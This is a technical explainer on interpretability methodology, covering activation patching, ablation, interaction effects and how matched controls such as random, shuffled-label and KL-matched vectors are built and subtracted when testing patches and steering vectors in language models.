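It is tempting to explain every component that matters under patching but not under ablation by self-repair. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that this disagreement can arise in a model with no repair at all. Each component $i$ adds a fixed vector multiplied by a number $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the input, and the score is linear. Let $\beta_i$ be how much the score rises when $\alpha_i$ rises by 1. With $s$ for the source input and $b$ for the base input, the two interventions change the score by

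$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(s) - \alpha_i(b)\big), \qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(b).$$

The effect of patching a component depends on how much the component differs between the runs. The effect of ablation, which here means deleting the component's contribution, depends on how large that contribution is in the base run. Either quantity can be large when the other is small.

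The simplest case has two components and a score of $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$, whose sign determines the answer. Both components are 1 on the source input and −0.5 on the base input, so the scores are 2 and −1. Patching either component into the base run gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is sufficient to flip the answer. Ablating either one in the base run, by setting it to 0, gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so neither component is necessary for the original answer.

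The interaction effect in this example is exactly zero, so noising and denoising give the same result. Replacing a state with zero measures a different effect from replacing it with the state from another prompt.

Khemais also connects this kind of redundancy with patches that overshoot the source run. The construction doesn't support that connection, because patching one of $n$ identical components gives a recovery of only $1/n$. However, a small trained transformer did show both redundancy and overshoot in its first-layer MLP. Patching that MLP gave a median recovery of 1.043 and flipped 85% of answers, while ablating its weights left the model correct on 57% of the base inputs.

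### Remove the interaction or report it?

The pure effect leaves out the interaction, so it isolates what a component does by itself, but ranking heads by it would miss much of the circuit on the John-and-Mary task. Nine heads help detect the repeated name. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 does under denoising, at 19th. L8H6, whose output signals which name the name movers should ignore, ranks first under noising and 133rd under denoising.

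The choice of corrupted prompt explains why. The name movers can only copy names that are in the prompt, and the corrupted prompt contains neither of the names being scored. A signal about which name to ignore therefore can't change the logit difference much. The heads that send this signal matter only when the rest of the model is processing the original names.

Ranking by the natural effect fails in the opposite way. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank 4th to 12th by denoising but 15th to 128th by noising.

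Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the interaction as a diagnostic and not try to eliminate it. I think this is right, because a large interaction indicates that the component's importance depends on the prompts, and its sign suggests which ranking will miss the component. A large interaction can also indicate that the effect of a control patch may not depend on the run in the same way as that of the real patch. Reporting the interaction takes fairly little compute, because the unpatched runs are shared and each component needs only one more patched run.

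Measuring every interaction takes much more computation. A group of 26 heads has over 67 million subsets of two or more heads, and each subset has its own cross-interaction. Gong and colleagues instead remove a chosen set of components and measure how another component's effect changes, which gives the sum of all the interactions between that component and the set. The researcher needs some idea of which set to remove.

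The averages can also hide a lot of variation across prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the pure effect was larger than its average. The signs were easy to interpret in GPT-2 small partly because earlier researchers had worked out each head's role by ablating groups of heads. In a less familiar model, a negative interaction is a good reason to patch components together, but it doesn't establish that one of them is a backup.

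## How is a matched control built, and what does subtracting it remove?

Overwriting an internal state disturbs a model regardless of what the new state contains, and this disturbance alone can change the score. To estimate how much of a patch's effect comes from the disturbance, experimenters run a matched control, a second intervention that disturbs the model similarly but lacks the content being tested. They then subtract the control's effect from the patch's effect.

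Clinical trials use a placebo arm for the same reason. Patients who take a drug may improve because of the drug, because they expect to improve, or because the illness was passing anyway. The last two causes also apply to patients on the placebo, so the difference in improvement between the groups estimates the drug's effect. Unlike in a trial, the experimenter in a patching experiment can rerun the same prompt without the patch to see what would have happened anyway, so the control only has to reproduce the disturbance that patching causes.

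A matched control uses the same site and procedure as the real patch, and usually a change of the same size. What else it should share depends on which other explanations the experimenter wants to exclude.

### The control-adjusted effect

You and colleagues give an explicit formula for this subtraction. In their task, a language model sees a multiple-choice question and can either answer it or ask an expert, which may cost points. Five labels stand for the four answers and for asking. The decision margin compares the probability of asking with that of the most probable answer:

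$$m = \log P(\text{ask}) - \max_{1 \le j \le 4} \log P(\text{answer}_j).$$

The model asks if $m$ is positive. Oddly, introducing a small cost made some models ask more often, by 5.0 percentage points in Qwen3-4B. To find states that carry this reaction, the experimenters copied a state from a run with the cost into a run on the same question without it. The control-adjusted effect of a patch at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ is

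$$\Delta^f_{k \leftarrow k'}(\ell, t) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{2}\Big[\big(f^{P}_{ikr} - f^{0,P}_{ikr}\big) - \big(f^{R}_{ikr} - f^{0,R}_{ikr}\big)\Big].$$

The terms are:

- $k$ is the condition of the base run, such as free help, and $k'$ is the condition of the source run, such as help that costs 0.1 points.
- $f$ is the measured output. It is either the margin $m$ or an indicator $Y$, which is 1 if the model asks and 0 if it answers.
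- $P$ marks the run with the real patch, and $R$ marks the run with a random perturbation of equal length.
- The superscript 0 marks the unmodified run in condition $k$, processed in the same batch as the intervention it is compared with.
- $i$ runs over the $n$ questions and $r$ over two ways of assigning labels to actions, so the sum has $2n$ terms.

The experiments compared each intervention with its own unmodified run before the subtraction. In exact arithmetic, the two unmodified runs would be identical and cancel. But the experiments used low-precision arithmetic, in which a model's output can vary slightly with the batch, so separate baselines remove that variation too.

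Here is an example with two questions. All the numbers are invented, and the output is the margin.

| Question and labels | Real patch, before → after | Change | Random control, before → after | Change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first order | −0.50 → 0.70 | 1.20 | −0.48 → −0.28 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1, second order | −0.80 → 0.20 | 1.00 | −0.80 → −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2, first order | 0.30 → 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.32 → 0.22 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
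| 2, second order | −0.05 → 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 → 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.90 | | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The patch raises the margin by 0.90, but a random disturbance alone raises it by 0.15, so the control-adjusted effect is 0.75. The patch also switches three of the four runs from answering to asking, while the control switches one, so the adjusted effect on the asking rate is 75% − 25% = 50 percentage points.

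### Patching in both directions

You and colleagues also ran every patch in reverse, copying the state from the run without the cost into the run with it. If the state carries the reaction to the cost, the reverse patch should lower the margin. They summarise the two directions as

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta_{\text{forward}} - \Delta_{\text{reverse}}\big).$$

Patching in both directions provides a further control. Suppose the forward effect is $s + g$ and the reverse effect is $-s + g$, where $s$ depends on the content and $g$ is a push towards asking that any copied state would give. Half the difference between the two effects, $T$, then equals $s$, because $g$ cancels. For example, if the forward effect were 0.75 and the reverse effect −0.45, $T$ would be 0.60 and $g$ would be 0.15. A random vector could miss this push if only states copied from real runs produce it.

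The experiment used Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-4-E4B. The experimenters first scanned eight layers on 128 questions from a separate dataset and ranked the sites by the average size of $T$. They then fixed one layer at each of two positions, the cost figure and the last token of the prompt. They tested the patches on 512 science questions only after fixing these sites. If they had chosen the sites on the test questions, they would have tended to pick those where noise happened to enlarge the effect.

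They tested three changes to the prompt: adding a cost for asking, raising that cost until asking always loses points, and describing the cost as a wait. With three models, two positions and two versions of the task, this gives 36 comparisons, each with a forward and a reverse test. A comparison counted as a success only if both tests had the expected sign, had confidence intervals that excluded zero, and remained significant after correction for all 72 tests.

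Of the 36 comparisons, 18 succeeded. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, patches at both positions reproduced the effect of introducing a cost. In all three models, patches at the last token reproduced the effect of the waiting wording, while patches at the cost number did not. The test is fairly strict, and the failures make the successes more credible, because passing would be weak evidence if every site passed.

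### What an equal-norm random control removes

A short calculation shows what the subtraction does. Let $w$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the state, and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives, which measures curvature. A movement $\delta$ changes the score by about

$$w \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

The real patch moves the state by $\Delta = h_s - h_b$, which has length $\rho$. The control moves it by a vector of the same length in a random direction. Opposite directions are equally likely, so the first term averages to zero over many random vectors. In a state with $d$ dimensions, the second term averages to $\rho^2\,\text{tr}(H)/2d$, where $\text{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures along all the axes. The control-adjusted effect is therefore about

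$$w \cdot \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta^\top H \Delta - \frac{\rho^2\,\text{tr}(H)}{d}\right).$$

Subtracting the effect of an equal-norm random control removes the average effect of moving the state that far, which could include a general loss of confidence that pulls the logit difference towards zero. The subtraction leaves the whole of $w \cdot \Delta$, which includes the effect of everything that differed between the two prompts. If the source state also carried a new topic or format, their effects remain in the adjusted score, so this control doesn't correct for entanglement.

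A control can only remove the effect of other content if it contains that content. Suppose the base prompt is "Which city is the Colosseum in? Answer in one word." and the source prompt is "Which city is the Louvre in? Answer in a full sentence." A good control source would be "Which city is the Colosseum in? Answer in a full sentence.", which has the source's format but the base's landmark. If the real patch raises the logit difference by 6 and this control raises it by 4 (invented numbers), the format accounts for 4 and the landmark for the remaining 2. This assumes that the two effects add, which can fail if they interact within the model.

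### The main kinds of control

The table lists the most common controls.

| Control | What it shares with the real patch | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replacement (overwriting a state with itself) | Site and code | A bug in the patching code, or numerical error |
| Equal-norm random vector | Site and size of the movement | Any movement of this size has the effect |
| State from an unrelated prompt | Site, and a state that the model really produces | Any natural state from another run has the effect |
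| State from a different item of the same task | Site, task and prompt template | The task or template produces the effect, whatever the item |
| Shuffled labels | Examples, method of extracting a direction, and size | Any direction extracted from these examples has the effect |
| Another layer or position | Source and base prompts | The patch works wherever it is made |
| Matched displacement | Number of neurons, their layers, and how far each moves relative to its normal variation | The chosen neurons matter only because they moved further |
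| Matched output disruption | Amount of change in the output on unrelated prompts | Any equally disruptive intervention has the effect |

Self-replacement overwrites a state with itself, so it should change nothing. You et al. ran both self-replacement and random perturbations, but their formula subtracts only the effect of the random perturbations.

Matched output disruption usually relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $p$ gives the model's next-token probabilities without the intervention and $q$ gives them with it, then

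$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the intervention doesn't change the output probabilities. If a vocabulary has two words with probabilities (0.5, 0.5), changing them to (0.6, 0.4) gives a divergence of 0.02, and changing them to (0.9, 0.1) gives 0.51. Interventions are matched on divergence rather than vector length because two vectors of equal length can disrupt the output by very different amounts.

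### States from unrelated prompts

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied how language models plan rhymes. The model sees the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and writes the second. Ma and Rui replaced the state at the last word of the first line with the state from a line ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". One successful continuation was "and hoped that someone would appear."

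The experiment included two controls at the same position. One replaced the state with zeros, and the other replaced it with a state from a sentence about the weather. On the fright/fear prompt, the real patch produced the new rhyme in up to 96% of samples in Gemma-3-27B and up to 90% in Qwen3-32B. Both controls stayed near zero at every layer, and the upper end of their 95% intervals never exceeded 17%.

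These numbers make the gap look slightly clearer than it is, because the peaks come from the best layer on one pair of prompts, while the control rates are pooled over several pairs. Averaged over five pairs, the peak for Qwen3-32B falls to 74%, with an interval from 55% to 93%, which is still far above the controls.

The outcome measure also makes this a fairly easy test for the real patch to pass. A damaged model is unlikely to rhyme with a word that isn't in its prompt, so a disturbance that carries no content should score close to zero. Controls matter more for scores like logit difference, where general damage can look like a half-successful patch.

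The paper's main claim is about the line break, but the zero and weather controls cover only the last word. In Gemma-3-27B, control of the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30, and patching the line break produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. Ma and Rui also traced the transfer to five attention heads. Patching only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break gave 57%, while patching random sets of heads gave 0%. This is good evidence that the effect at the line break is specific too.

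### States from other items of the same task

A control state from another item of the same task matches the real source more closely than one from a sentence about the weather, which differs in almost every way. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave models prompts that redefine a familiar word, such as "small means big", and then asked for a synonym of "small". The right answer under this rule is "big", but the usual meaning favours "tiny". A neutral version of the prompt replaces "small" with a vague word, which removes the conflict and increases the lead of "big" over "tiny".

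Wang copied states from the neutral prompt into the conflict prompt at three positions: the defined word, the word that gives its new meaning, and the later query word. Across five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, this restored almost all of the lost lead, with recoveries from 0.92 to 1.06. In three of the models, though, the patch enters at layer 2 or 3. The defined word and the query word are the only tokens that differ between the two prompts, so an early patch at these positions nearly replaces the whole input, and high recovery is expected.

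The controls are more informative. One took all three states from another item, and average recoveries were between −0.58 and −4.16. Wang drew 50 random pairings per model, and all of them gave negative recovery. A narrower control swapped only the state at the word giving the new meaning and kept the correct states at the defined word and the query word. Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model, and the average was again negative in every model.

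Wang then looked at the two answers' logits separately. The correct patch lowered the familiar answer's logit by 3.1 to 11.1, and the controls lowered it by 5.3 to 13.7, so the controls would have seemed at least as effective to someone who measured only that answer. But the controls also lowered the right answer's logit by 7.6 to 16.9, whereas the correct patch changed it by less than 2 in four of the models and lowered it by about 7 in the fifth.

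These results rule out the possibility that any state from a neutral prompt would restore the lead. They don't show that the model stores a link between the two words at the swapped position. The other item usually has a different new meaning, so the swap may simply insert the wrong word, as Wang acknowledges. Separating these explanations would require a control item with the same new meaning but a different defined word.

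### Matching how far each neuron moves

Some methods choose components in a way that guarantees a large intervention. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selects neurons whose activations for one language are well separated from those for other languages. To test such a neuron, the experimenters replace its activation with its average over the other languages. This changes the activation more when the languages are better separated, so a large effect could result from the size of the change.

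To check this, they randomly drew as many neurons from each layer as the method had selected there, excluding the selected ones. They shifted each neuron by as many standard deviations as its selected counterpart, typically 1.6 to 2.2. Standard deviations are a sensible unit because the same absolute shift can be trivial for one neuron and extreme for another.

The outcome measured was the rise in the model's average loss per token on text in the chosen language. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the selected neurons raised the loss by 1.198, and patching the control neurons raised it by 0.013. In SmolLM3-3B, the increases were 1.395 and 0.010. Subtracting the control would remove only about 1% of the effect.

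The other languages provide a second comparison. In Llama, the control neurons raised the loss on those languages by 0.013 as well, so their small effect was not selective. The selected neurons raised it by only 0.006, which strengthens the result considerably because general damage should harm all the languages.

### Moving the patch to another site

An experimenter can also keep the source run and change where the patch goes. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, studied models that take speech as input and often miss the speaker's tone. They paired recordings that had the same or nearly the same words but a different intonation or emotion, then copied the late-layer state at the final position from one recording's run into the other's. They measured the log-odds of one description of the tone against the other.

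The table gives some of the results. The first number in each cell is for patching towards "question" or "happy", and the second is for patching in the opposite direction.

| Model and contrast | Final position, late layer | All positions, late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, question/statement | +1.15 / −1.15 | +1.15 / −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, happy/sad | +3.23 / −3.17 | +1.12 / −1.52 |
| Phi-4-MM, question/statement | +1.69 / −1.80 | +3.19 / +1.65 |
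| Phi-4-MM, happy/sad | +1.00 / −1.08 | −0.10 / −2.89 |

They also patched the final position at layer 1 as a control, which had almost no effect. They infer that the main result isn't a generic consequence of swapping states. That seems too strong. The final token is the same in both runs and has had little chance to take in the audio by layer 1, so the two states are probably almost identical and swapping them barely disturbs the model. The control shows that the relevant information reaches the final position after layer 1, but it doesn't test what an equally large disturbance would do at the late layer.

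The reversal of sign is better evidence, because a generic disturbance would tend to push the answer the same way whichever recording supplied the state. The main patch's effects are instead nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. But the patch in Qwen2.5-Omni is at layer 26 of 28, where a copied state may already contain most of the answer.

The results for patching all positions are hard to interpret. If two runs have the same number of positions, the states at one layer together determine the answer, so patching all of them should reproduce the other run's answer, and the forward and reverse effects should be exact opposites. The effects in the table are not close to opposite, and in Phi-4-MM patching in either direction pushed the answer towards "question". Peng and Nuchged say that replacing many states can be expected to upset the symmetry, but the recordings may also have had different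 lengths, so that the positions didn't line up. If so, this control measures the misalignment as well as the effect of patching more positions.

### Three controls for the same direction

Different controls rule out different explanations, so it helps to run several against the same intervention. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) does this for steering vectors. Each vector is the average difference between states for answers that show a behaviour and states for answers that don't. The study covers seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery of the user's opinions, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

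Raj first chose the layer and strength of each intervention on separate data, which gave 109 distinct interventions. Each one then faced 20 control directions of each of three kinds:

- **Equal norm:** a random vector with the same length as the real one.
- **Shuffled labels:** a vector built from the same pairs of answers, but with the two answers in each pair swapped at random half of the time. Raj then rescaled it to the real vector's length.
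- **Matched disruption:** a random vector scaled until its average KL divergence on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours was within 10% of the real vector's. This succeeded for 94.7% of the controls.

The outcome was the change in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, with changes in the intended direction counted as positive. The real vectors had a mean gain of 0.124 (interval 0.105 to 0.144). The table pools the control results across the four models.

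| Control | Mean gain of the control | Real gain minus control | Interventions that beat the 97.5th percentile of their controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal norm | 0.001 | 0.123 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 0.123 | 73% |
| Matched disruption | 0.003 | 0.120 | 84% |

The mean gains for all three controls are close to zero almost by construction, so they offer little reassurance. A random vector or one built from shuffled labels is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so first-order effects cancel in the average even if individual vectors have large effects.

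The last column is more useful because it depends on the spread of the controls. With shuffled labels, more than a quarter of the real vectors failed to beat the 97.5th percentile. In Llama 3.1, nearly half failed, even though the shuffled vectors' mean gain was only 0.003. A likely reason is that a shuffled vector can keep part of the real direction, which the rescaling then enlarges. Raj treats these percentages as descriptive because 20 vectors are too few to estimate a 97.5th percentile well.

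### Subtracting the control or showing it alongside

Raj and You et al. subtract their controls, and Wang subtracts the narrower swap control. The other three studies only show the control next to the real effect. Subtracting makes little difference to the estimate when the control is close to zero, as with the rhymes and the language neurons. It matters more when the control has a sizeable effect, for three reasons.

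An effect reported without subtracting the control may overstate what the copied content did. In the invented example above, the effect is 0.90 before subtraction and 0.75 after it.

Showing two results side by side also doesn't test the difference between them. Suppose a patch has an effect of 0.25 and its control an effect of 0.10, each with a margin of error of 0.12 (invented numbers). The difference is 0.15 and, if the two errors are independent, its margin is $\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.12^2} \approx 0.17$, so the interval includes zero. These results don't establish that the effect is specific, even though the patch's effect is significantly above zero and the control's is not. Running both interventions on the same prompts usually narrows the margin, because prompts that respond strongly to one tend to respond strongly to the other. The rhyme study's published peaks and controls come from different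 sets of prompts, so a reader can't calculate a paired difference from them.

Subtraction can change which sites a researcher studies. Some layers may be sensitive to any disturbance, and a scan of raw effects would rank them highly. You et al. avoided this by subtracting the random control before choosing their sites.

The adjusted effect should be reported alongside the two raw effects. An adjusted effect of 0.5 could come from 0.55 − 0.05 or from 2.5 − 2.0. The second is much less trustworthy because a small mismatch between patch and control could produce the entire difference. Subtraction also makes little sense if the control has a strong effect in the opposite direction. In the word-redefinition experiment, subtracting the swap control turns one model's recovery of 0.99 into a difference of about 5.3.

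### A procedure for a controlled patch

The following steps combine the best features of these designs:

1. Write down the content under test and the other explanations that need excluding. Choose source and base prompts that differ in as little else as possible.
2. Choose a score and predict the sign of the effect in each direction. For a logit difference, record both answers' logits as well.
3. Overwrite a state with itself at each candidate site. If the output changes by more than numerical error, fix the code before going further.
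4. Choose at least two controls. An equal-norm random vector estimates the effect of moving the state. A natural state that shares the source's format and topic, but not the tested content, estimates the effect of what else was copied.
5. Scan for sites on a separate set of prompts, using the control-adjusted effect. Then fix the sites before looking at the test prompts.
6. On each test prompt, run the unmodified model, the real patch and several draws of each control. Check that the controls really match the patch in size, or in whatever else they are meant to share.
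7. For each prompt, subtract the unmodified output from each result, average over the draws of a control, and subtract that average from the effect of the real patch. Do this separately for each kind of control.
8. Average over prompts, and calculate the confidence interval by resampling prompts. Extra random draws on the same prompt don't count as extra prompts. Correct for the number of sites and comparisons tested.
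9. Repeat the experiment with the source and base prompts exchanged.
10. Report the raw effect, each control's effect and spread, and the adjusted effect. For a learned direction, add the effect of whole-state patching at the same site.

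## When does subtracting a control mislead?

Suppose the copied content would by itself change the output by $S$, and the disturbance that comes with the patch would change it by $N_P$. Let $I$ be their interaction, the part of the change that appears only when both are present. The control lacks the tested content, so its effect is just its own disturbance, $N_C$. The measured effects and their difference are then

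$$\begin{aligned}
E_P &= S + N_P + I\\
E_C &= N_C\\
E_P - E_C &= S + (N_P - N_C) + I
\end{aligned}$$

The difference equals $S$ if the patch and the control have the same non-specific effect ($N_P = N_C$) and the effects of content and disturbance are additive on the chosen output scale ($I = 0$).

Experimenters can't directly check whether $I$ is zero. They can measure the interaction between a component and the rest of the model by running all four combinations of clean and corrupted, but here one combination is missing because they can't copy content into a state without overwriting that state. With a perfectly matched control, the control-adjusted effect is therefore $S + I$, the effect of the content in a model that is already disturbed.

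Subtracting a control understates the content's effect when the damage from patching shrinks the model's preferences. Suppose the unpatched logit difference is −4, the content would raise it by 8, and the damage halves whatever the logit difference would have been. The control gives −2, an effect of 2. The real patch gives (−4 + 8) / 2 = 2, an effect of 6. Subtracting leaves 4, half of the content's true effect. Patching in the reverse direction has the same problem, giving −4 instead of −8. A researcher can check for this by comparing the control's logit difference with the unpatched one across many prompts. If the ratio is always about one half, dividing the adjusted effect by one half recovers the 8, provided the real patch does the same damage as the control.

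### The choice of scale

Effects that add in logits don't add in probabilities or in yes/no outcomes. In the invented example below, the disturbance raises the logit difference (LD) by 1 and the content raises it by 2.5. With two possible answers, the probability of the source answer is $1/(1 + e^{-LD})$.

| Run | Logit difference | Probability | Gives source answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | −3 | 0.05 | 0 |
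| Control: disturbance only | −2 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Real patch: disturbance and content | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Content only (impossible to run) | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0 |
| **Real patch minus control** | 2.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| **Content only minus unpatched** | 2.5 | 0.33 | 0 |

Subtracting the control measures the content's effect correctly in logits. In probabilities it overstates that effect by half, and in yes/no outcomes it attributes a flip to the content that the content couldn't have produced alone. The error also depends on the prompt. If the unpatched logit difference were −6, the same patch and control would differ by only 0.07 in probability, and the model would give the same answer under both.

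Real measurements show the same unevenness. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly when reworded. For 187 such failures, they moved the final position's state at layer 54 of 64 in four equal steps towards its value on the original wording. They measured the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer and the share of failures that the move repaired.

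| Step towards the original state | Added lead, in logits | Added repairs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1.11 | 17.6 |
| Second quarter | 1.16 | 33.7 |
| Third quarter | 1.21 | 17.7 |
| Last quarter | 1.31 | 11.7 |

The steps are nearly equal in logits, but the second repaired almost three times as many answers as the last. If a control accounted for the first quarter, counting repairs would make the content look more effective than it is. It is therefore safer to subtract in logits and report each arm's rate of changed answers separately. Subtracting in logits still doesn't guarantee that the effects add, as the example of halved preferences shows.

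### Why a random vector can be too weak

A random vector of the same length as the patch moves the state as far, but spreads that movement over every dimension. If later layers respond mainly to $k$ directions out of $d$, on average only $k/d$ of the random vector's squared length lies along them. For 16 directions in a state of 4,096 numbers, that is 0.4%.

Vectors taken from real states can be much more concentrated in a few directions than random vectors are. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied steering vectors in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions along which the state most affects the choice between answer letters, at most 16 of them, held 15.4% of the vectors' squared length and carried 96.3% of one measured effect. A random vector would have only about 0.4% of its squared length in those directions. If damage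 grows with the square of the movement along them, a random vector of the same length would do about 40 times less damage (0.154 / 0.004). Subtracting its effect would then remove almost none of the damage done by the real vector.

Measurements on GPT-2 suggest that the problem begins early in the network. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that, for very small movements from layer 3 onwards, the model's loss changed significantly more along the difference between two real states than along random directions, even random ones adjusted to the covariance of real states. For larger movements, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that the sharpest change in output came after a shorter distance when a state was pushed towards another real state than when it was pushed towards a random one.

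Part of this sensitivity comes from removing the original state. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) compares two ways of moving the state at layer 6. One moves it towards another state, which removes part of the original. The other moves it along the difference between two unrelated states. The first changed the output more, both with real states and with covariance-matched random ones. A whole-state patch always removes the original state, whereas adding a random vector leaves all of it in place. So does adding the difference between two randomly paired real states, which *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses as a control matched in everything except meaning. Copying in the state from an unrelated prompt is a closer match for whole-state patching.

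A weak control can make a generic effect look specific. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tests whether models can report where, among ten positions, a concept vector was injected into their states. With random vectors of equal length, Qwen named the right position in 0.84% of trials, LLaMA in 6.71% and Gemma in 0%, and none reported an injection more often than in clean runs. The paper infers that the models respond to the content of the injected vector, not merely to the presence of an injection. But the models might detect any disturbance along the directions they read, and a random vector hardly disturbs those. A meaningless vector confined to directions in which the states naturally vary would better separate these explanations.

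In a pilot for *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered models as they wrote stories, using a direction that predicts whether the next event will change the relationships between characters. In Gemma-4-31B, at the two highest strengths, all 30 stories were incoherent, whether the steering was along the direction or against it. A random vector of the same length made none incoherent. Subtracting its effect would have left all of this damage in the result, and steering against the direction would have looked successful because incoherent stories contain no social events.

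Random vectors sometimes disturb the model more than meaningful ones do, though. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) reports that in an early test on GPT-2-XL, a vector for anger changed the next-token probabilities less than a random vector of similar length did.

### One steering vector and four controls

The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested a common kind of steering vector against several alternatives of equal length. Each prompt gave ten worked examples of a task, then a query. In the base prompts, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They built the vector by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads over 45 correct prompts, and added it at the last token of the shuffled prompts.

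Qwen2.5-7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English into Spanish. The experimenters used separate data to choose one layer and one strength for each model, then tested on 64 new prompts. They measured how much the right answer's log-probability rose relative to a wrong answer's, and divided this by the rise from copying the correct prompt's final-position state at the chosen layer and every later layer.

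The table gives each direction's score and what remains of the tested vector's effect after subtracting it.

| Direction, at equal length | Qwen score | Qwen remainder | Llama score | Llama remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested vector | 0.544 | – | 0.824 | – |
| Random vector | 0.175 | 0.369 | −0.316 | 1.140 |
| Vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.121 | −0.028 | 0.852 |
| Average change from shuffled to correct prompts | 0.613 | −0.069 | 0.085 | 0.739 |
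| The same change on the prompt itself | 0.612 | −0.068 | −0.101 | 0.925 |

In Qwen, the vector for another task did at least as well as the tested vector, so nothing in the result is specific to the past tense. The intervals for the two vectors overlap (0.38 to 0.72 and 0.51 to 0.84), so the other task's vector may not be better. With only the random control, a researcher would conclude that about two thirds of the effect is specific to the tested vector. In Llama, by contrast, the tested vector's effect remains whichever control one subtracts.

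The scoring may explain part of the result in Qwen. The wrong answer came from the same set of outputs as the right one, so it was presumably the past tense of some other verb. Anything that helps the model answer about the right word would then raise the score, and several of these vectors might do that.

All the directions in the table were also far larger than natural changes. The tested vector had a length of 210.8 in Qwen and 20.2 in Llama, respectively 77 and 26 times the median distance between the shuffled and correct prompts' states at that site. When the experimenters shrank it to the natural distance, its score fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. Giving the arms equal length makes them comparable with each other but doesn't bring them closer to the natural distribution.

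### When the control contains the tested content

If a control retains some of what it is supposed to lack, subtracting it removes part of the real effect. This can happen with shuffled labels, where the experimenter randomly flips the sign of each example's contribution before averaging. *SteerCheck* (2026) points out that the resulting vector can still be geometrically related to the tested one.

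A short calculation shows why collecting more examples doesn't help. Suppose each pair of examples differs by a shared vector $\mu$ plus unrelated noise of length $s$. After random sign flips, the average over $n$ pairs keeps a part along $\mu$ with a typical length of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{n}$, and noise of about $s/\sqrt{n}$. Both shrink at the same rate, and rescaling the vector to its original length undoes the shrinking. The typical cosine similarity with $\mu$ is therefore about

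$$\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2 + s^2}},$$

whatever the number of pairs. It is 0.45 if the noise is twice as long as $\mu$ and 0.71 if they are equally long, so the control is worst for the cleanest concepts. This could be why Raj's shuffled controls were harder to beat than the random ones.

### Controls that move the output

Random vectors can also have a consistent effect of their own. In Llama, Shih's random vector scored −0.316, with an interval that excludes zero, so subtracting it raised the tested vector's effect from 0.824 to 1.140. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a stronger case, in models that grade text. On one pair of tasks, the real vectors raised the expected score from 3.48 to 3.82, while all ten sets of random vectors lowered it to between 1.90 and 2.80. Subtracting the control raises the measured effect from 0.34 to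 between 1.02 and 1.92, and most of that adjusted effect comes from the random vectors lowering the score.

The inflated estimate is right if the real vector does the same damage as the control and its content overcomes that damage. If the real vector avoids the damage, the extra 0.7 to 1.6 does not come from its content. The measurements are consistent with both possibilities.

Jung and colleagues' main experiment shows how much the reading can change. They generated 100 stories per condition with OLMo-3.1-32B and measured the share of events that changed relationships between characters. At strength 16, a single fixed random vector orthogonal to the tested direction lowered this share by 6.58 percentage points (interval 1.92 to 11.16).

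| Strength | Random vector | Push towards social events: raw → adjusted | Push away: raw → adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −3.1 | +3.6 → +6.7 | −13.7 → −10.6 |
| 16 | −6.6 | +17.1 → +23.7 | −24.4 → −17.8 |
| 32 | −7.8 | +26.1 → +33.9 | −32.7 → −24.9 |

At strengths 16 and 32, the push away from social events was stronger than the push towards them before the control was subtracted, but weaker afterwards. At strength 8, the push towards social events had a significant effect compared with the random vector but not compared with no steering. Nearly half of that adjusted effect comes from the random vector lowering the share. A different random vector might have raised it, but only one was drawn, so there is no way to tell.

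Comparing the two opposite pushes avoids the problem because the control cancels out. At strength 16, half the difference between their effects is 20.7 points with or without subtracting the control. Jung and colleagues also report both comparisons, so readers can see how much the control contributes.

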